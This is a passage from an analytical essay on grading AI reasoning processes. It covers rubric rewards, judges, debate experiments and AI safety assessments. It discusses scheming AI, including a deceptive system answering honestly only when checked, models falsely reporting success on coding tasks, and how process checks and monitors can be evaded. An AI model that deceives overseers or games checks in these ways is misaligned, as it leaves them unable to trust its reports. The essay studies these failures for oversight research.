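Random removal slowed the decline but didn't stop it. It also works less well when criteria overlap. If three criteria reward the same thing and each has a 50% chance of removal, all three are removed only one time in eight. Removing related criteria as a group raises that to one time in two, and this improved the results further. The EQM patterns overlap heavily, so anyone using them as a reward should probably group them too. But a changing rubric can't make up for something that none of its criteria cover, such as the virus's mutation rate.

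A simpler remedy may be to keep a separate judge out of the training and stop when that judge's score peaks. On science questions, the model trained on the full rubric scored 67.5% at its peak, well above the late scores with criteria removed. The training judge's score could not be used to decide when to stop, because it kept rising. Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that needs no outside judge. They gave the model the rubric, had it write answers, and measured how likely it would have been to write the same answers without the rubric. This measure peaked within 100 training steps of the panel's score.

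It is hard to keep a score for evaluation only. Anthropic reported that it had accidentally exposed about 8% of its models' chains of thought to the reward while training Claude Mythos, and that the same error had affected two earlier models. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes other incidents at the company. A score can also influence training without entering the reward. Developers who train 100 versions of a system and release the one with the best EQM score are making the same best-of-100 choice among whole models.

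The most direct defence is to keep checking process scores against resolved questions. In their article on managing intelligence agencies, Tetlock and Mellers recommend that agencies use measured accuracy to test how they select, train and reward analysts. The closest thing to a test of this idea comes from the group that was held accountable for both process and outcomes, which was nearly as accurate as the outcome group and gave explanations nearly as persuasive as the process group's.

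To check, the ministry would have to grade new memos after every major change to the system, wait for their questions to resolve, and recalculate the correlation between grades and accuracy. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a correlation has fallen from .19 to zero, officials would need about 430 independent questions from before the change and another 430 from after it. A random sample of the system's ordinary forecasts would be best, since developers could train the system for a special test set. If developers change the system every few months, the next version may arrive before officials have finished checking the last one.

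## What process grading offers the supervision of capable AI

AI companies use AI for a growing share of their research, including research into whether their next model will be safe. Much of this work ends in a judgment that nobody can test quickly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is one such judgment, made by people with unusual access to the company. Mowshowitz (2026) summarises its main conclusion in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement): AI capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and most of the speed-up probably comes from AI doing research.

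Outsiders can hardly grade the reasoning behind that estimate. METR explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence it found most informative. Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. Grading a process requires access to it, which a company may refuse to give in order to protect its secrets.

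### Judging whether the next model is safe

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) separates crisp research tasks, such as proving a theorem, from fuzzy ones, which have no clear test of success. People may still judge a fuzzy task well, just as anyone can see whether a photograph contains a bus, even if they can't say exactly how they know. The dangerous tasks are the hard-to-supervise fuzzy ones, which the paper describes as "tasks without clear evaluation criteria, for which human judgement is systematically flawed".

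Their main example is the overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that a new AI system is not scheming. A scheming system strategically pursues a hidden objective. Under a popular plan, each generation of AI would help to assess the next. Nobody can safely check this estimate by putting the system where it could do serious harm and waiting. Researchers use stand-ins instead, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and someone has to judge how much the results reveal about the real system.

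Scientists often make bad judgments of this kind and correct them later. Many nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible ether, until an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 led them to abandon the idea. But a company that wrongly judges its new system safe may discover the mistake only after releasing it.

The assessment can fail even if every study in it is sound. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence against scheming but all depend on one theory of how models behave. Suppose an overseer starts with a 50% probability of scheming, and each paper reports a result that is twice as likely from a safe system as from a scheming one. If the papers are independent, the odds of scheming fall to 1 in 2¹⁰, a probability of about 0.1%. But suppose the overseer still gives the theory a 10% chance of being false, in which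 case the papers are worthless. The probability of scheming is then

0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 50% = 5.1%,

about fifty times higher. Another hundred papers based on the same theory would leave it at about 5%.

People make such mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect them to be harder to spot in research by AI. Training on human approval removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. Some of the remaining errors will be unlike any a person would make. For example, an AI might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model being tested that it is in a test. Copies of one model also share blind spots and produce more work than anyone can read carefully, and their arguments may eventually become too hard for people to follow.

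### How METR scores work without an answer key

METR tests AI systems mainly on tasks with checkable answers, but its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also covers tasks that are hard to score. In one, models design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff judge whether the designs are good enough to use. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that every model was "clearly below the bar" a year ago, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 is now "borderline above the bar". But Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the staff considered none of the designs useful. METR is relying on a process score here because nobody yet knows which designs would lead to good research.

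Another task is grading philosophical arguments, which models still do worse than people. METR (2026) included such a task among the five it used to test Opus 5.5 before release. The arguments come from *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025), which contains 951 critiques of positions in ethics, AI safety, politics and other subjects. People rated each critique on how central its target was to the position, how successfully it attacked that target, whether its claims were correct, how clear it was, how much of it was irrelevant, and whether it kept to a single issue. They then gave it an overall score.

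One position in the dataset is an argument meant to derive a moral conclusion from facts alone: Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline, all her beliefs are true, and therefore Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". This is wrong, though it sounds right, because that premise only reports what someone believes. Three people gave the critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05 out of 1, while Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9 for strength and full marks for correctness. A better critique, which the raters scored between 0.95 and 1, is that the moral claim enters through the second premise.

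The example shows that a capable grader can use a rubric to tell a good objection from one that only sounds good. Grading a short critique takes about 5 to 15 minutes. But Emery Cooper rated 946 of the 951 critiques, and most had no other rater, so the ratings largely reflect one person's judgment and are not an independent measure of truth. A judge could also score well by noticing style, because the long critiques written by the researchers were almost always strong, while those written by models were more often weak.

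METR also limits what it concludes from such evidence. In its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) was confident that the model was a substantial step above its predecessor on verifiable tasks. It was less certain whether the model could fully automate AI research, and called this only "unlikely". The evaluation has few tasks that depend on judgment, so it can't support precise claims about progress on them.

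### Debate, critique and decomposition

In debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person or a weaker model decides which is right. Proponents hope that a false answer is harder to defend than to expose. A process standard gives the judge specific things to check, such as whether each side identified its sources and answered the other's best objection. Without such a standard, the judge may prefer the more fluent side.

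In critique, a second AI looks for faults in the first one's work, and a person decides whether the faults are real. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) cites research in which model-written critiques helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed. A process standard can make a critique a reason to reject the work. An official might not know what to do with a list of twelve complaints about the vaccine memo. But if the rule is that any correct objection to a central claim sends the memo back, the objection about fast mutation would be enough, however well the memo did on everything else.

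Decomposition splits a difficult question into easier ones and combines the answers. For the vaccine memo, one person could check the list of 40 earlier programmes while another looked into the virus. A process standard makes the records of this work comparable. If every part states its assumptions in the same form, an overseer can search for assumptions that recur and would notice, for example, that ten safety papers depend on one theory. The records would still omit any assumption that no author recognised.

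Decomposition also leaves some difficult judgments. For one part of a safety assessment, experts might have to judge how relevant an experiment on a small model, deliberately trained to misbehave, is to the new system. Bowkis and colleagues expect experts to disagree about such questions, though splitting the task still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole. Combining the answers is also difficult, because debate normally treats the parts as steps in a deductive argument, but in a safety assessment they are probabilities with related errors. Zhang and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but they disagreed widely about individual steps, and their combined verdict was unreliable.

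### Whether human judges reach the truth

Recent experiments have tested whether people judge better with this kind of help. In each, people chose between two answers, so random guessing would be right half the time.

| Experiment and method | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| **Claims about COVID-19** | | |
| Debate between two AIs | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| One AI adviser, wrong half the time | 61.4% | 60.0% |
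| **Little-known science and technology** | | |
| Debate between two AIs | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| One AI adviser, wrong half the time | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, then a weighted vote of several judges | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| **Law, medicine and an invented language** | | |
| Conversation with an AI that was right 75% of the time | 55% | 71% |
| Such an AI's answer, then web research | – | 74% |
| The same, with a list of questions to check | – | 73% |

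The COVID-19 results come from Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*. They recruited 68 people, half of whom were sceptical of mainstream views on the pandemic, and ran 448 sessions with each method. The judges did clearly better after a debate (Brier score 0.231) than after hearing a single adviser (0.335). But even after a debate, they did barely better than the 0.25 they would have scored by always answering 50%.

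When a single adviser argued against the correct answer, only 49% of the judges who had started with that answer still gave it. A persuasive system can therefore lead a weak judge to abandon a correct belief.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran the experiments on science and technology with 507 human judges. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known subjects, each speaking three times for up to 100 words. The improvement from 41.3% to 57.6% is statistically significant, but the percentages suggest that it comes from only about 92 judges. That many judges could easily score 57.6% by guessing. The judges also started below 50%, partly because the researchers made sure that about half of them held a false belief about the subject. Judges who abandoned such a belief and guessed would have improved.

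Debate didn't reliably make AI judges more accurate. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the fall could be due to chance. In discussions among similar judges, outnumbered judges gave in more often when they were right than when they were wrong.

The single advisers in these experiments were wrong half the time by design, so trusting them was a bad strategy. Real systems are usually right, and people know this. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested this more realistic case in *Confirmation bias* by telling participants that the AI was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time".

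In the first study, 192 people answered one question each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, they gave an answer, talked to GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked, and could then change their answer. The model was right on exactly three of each person's four questions. People's final answers were 71% correct, below the 75% they would have got by copying the model. Half of them had first read the model's arguments for both answers, which helped when the model was wrong but made no significant difference overall.

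The second study gave people better conditions. The researchers hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each. For every question, the freelancers read GPT-4's answer and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Half also received a list of questions to investigate, written by GPT-4 and ranked by priority. The list made no overall difference. Freelancers who had it got 73% correct, and those who didn't got 74%. Ten other people who did the research with no help from AI also got 73%.

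Doing research made the freelancers more confident in the AI's answer, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people became more confident whenever they found support for any of the AI's claims, including claims that had little to do with whether the answer was right. An official who checked the facts in the vaccine memo could likewise become more confident in the 15% with each fact they confirmed, although none of the facts concerns mutation.

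That list of questions is the closest thing in these experiments to a process standard, and its failure is discouraging. But experts thought only about 40% of the questions would lead a non-expert in a useful direction, so a better list might have helped. The experiments also used models from 2023, and stronger models are probably harder to supervise because people have less knowledge to add.

### A procedure for 1,000 estimates

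An overseer can combine these methods. Suppose the ministry's system has read the reports of 1,000 vaccine trials and estimated the probability that each trial's main conclusion would hold up if the patient data were reanalysed. Specialists need three working days to reanalyse one trial, so checking them all would take 3,000 days, and the ministry can pay for only 600 of those days. These numbers are invented.

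**Screening.** Officials have a language model grade the explanations and set aside the 100 with the lowest scores. The EQM studies support setting aside the worst-explained estimates. But AI systems rarely write as badly as the people in those studies, so the 100 might be barely worse than the rest. A well-written explanation that leaves out something important will pass.

**Coherence and peer checks.** Officials then ask the system in separate sessions how likely each conclusion is to fail. They also give another company's system the trial's data tables instead of the published report and ask for its estimate. They flag 150 estimates that contradict the system's other answer or differ widely from the second system's. A contradiction proves that at least one number is wrong, and the models that contradicted themselves most have tended to forecast worst. These checks miss any mistake the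 two systems share, such as failing to notice that a trial excluded patients who dropped out because they fell ill.

The specialists reanalyse 200 trials chosen at random: 40 from the low-scoring group, 40 from the flagged group and 120 from the 750 that passed everything. The ministry already distrusts the estimates for the first 80, but reanalysing those trials is the only way to learn whether the earlier steps reject the right estimates. The specialists should not see the system's estimates, since people who knew the AI's answer tended to find support for it.

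**Setting the weight.** Suppose 70% of the conclusions survive reanalysis. An official who knew nothing else could use 70% for every trial and get an average Brier score of 0.21. The ministry can combine that figure with the system's estimate:

adjusted estimate = 70% + w × (system's estimate − 70%).

A weight w of 1 accepts the system's estimate as it stands, and a weight of 0 ignores it. The best weight for each group is the one that would have given the lowest average Brier score in the sample. Writing probabilities as decimals, and outcomes as 1 or 0, it is

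w = sum of (estimate − 0.7)(outcome − 0.7) / sum of (estimate − 0.7)².

| Group | Estimates | Reanalysed | Brier score of the system's estimates | Best weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low process score | 100 | 40 | 0.28 | 0.1 |
| Failed a coherence or peer check | 150 | 40 | 0.23 | 0.4 |
| Passed everything | 750 | 120 | 0.16 | 0.8 |

An estimate of 20% would become 65% in the first group, 50% in the second and 30% in the third. Accepting the system's estimates unchanged in the first two groups would have been worse than using 70% every time.

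The weights are uncertain. If the estimates are typically about 30 points away from 70%, the weight of 0.8 has a margin of error of about 0.23, so the adjusted 30% could reasonably be anything from 18% to 42%. The margins for the smaller groups are nearly 0.5. The sample would therefore show that screening had found weaker estimates, but it would not show that the coherence and peer checks had. To know whether to keep those checks, the ministry would have to pay for more reanalyses.

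Unlike the earlier steps, the random sample measures the effect of mistakes that both systems share, since these worsen the Brier score and lower the weight. It doesn't show which of the remaining estimates contain them, and it is poor at finding rare errors. If seven of the 750 estimates that passed were deliberately false, the 120 reanalyses would miss all seven about 29% of the time. Even if specialists came across one, it would look like an ordinary bad estimate.

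The weight of 0.8 doesn't cover the 15% forecast for the hepatitis C vaccine or an estimate of whether a new AI system is scheming, since neither could have been in the sample. For the vaccine forecast, the ministry could start from 0.8 and reduce it, but it couldn't tell from the sample by how much.

### Whether a capable system would simply pass

One argument for relying on process grading is that reasoning is often easier to judge than conclusions. Cooper and colleagues point out that philosophers have settled few of their major debates, yet both sides often agree on which arguments are important. An overseer who can't tell whether a safety assessment is right may still notice that it ignores a serious objection.

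Zhang and colleagues show more formally that an overseer can have good reason to accept an AI's claim without knowing how the AI reached it, if each check has a known chance of exposing a false claim no matter how the AI responds. Suppose a memo makes 20 factual claims, one of them false, and an official checks ten at random. The official has a 50% chance of checking the false one. The AI can't improve its odds by clever writing, because it doesn't know which ten the official will choose.

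More checks also create more chances to reject a good memo. If the official wrongly finds fault with 5% of true claims and rejects the memo at the first failure, a memo with no errors has a 60% chance of passing ten checks (0.95¹⁰). The guarantee covers only the claims on the list. The official can check all 20 claims perfectly and still accept a memo that never mentions mutation.

Sceptics think the most serious errors will be the ones that pass process grading. Recchia and colleagues examined 72 conversations in which people reached the right answer although the model had at first got the question wrong. In 40 of them, people succeeded by drawing out contradictions, piecing together information from different questions, or both. A competent deceiver would avoid contradicting itself, and so would a system with a consistent but mistaken view. Current models already give overseers some reason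 for suspicion. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests in which GPT-5.5 falsely reported success on impossible coding tasks 29% of the time.

Sincere mistakes and deception call for different defences. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) found that models argue more persuasively for what they believe. If that holds for stronger systems, it is reassuring about lying but not about sincere mistakes. Sincere mistakes, however, should also affect questions that people can answer, so a random sample has a fair chance of revealing them. But a deceptive system could answer honestly whenever it expected someone to check, earn a weight of 0.8, and mislead the ministry only where no check was possible.

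Defenders of process grading could reply that a standard still makes deception harder, because a system that must name its sources, state its assumptions and say what would change its estimate gives investigators more to check later. This is a reasonable argument for requiring memos that include this information, but a weaker one for trusting a memo because it got a high grade.

Researchers could test how much a process standard helps reviewers catch errors. Bowkis and colleagues propose a contest in which one team instructs an AI to hide errors in a collection of research papers and another team, with AI help, tries to find them. They also suggest using questions that only experts can judge, so that someone knows the right answer. A test of a process standard would give it to only half of the reviewers, and the AI hiding the errors would have to know what the standard rewards.
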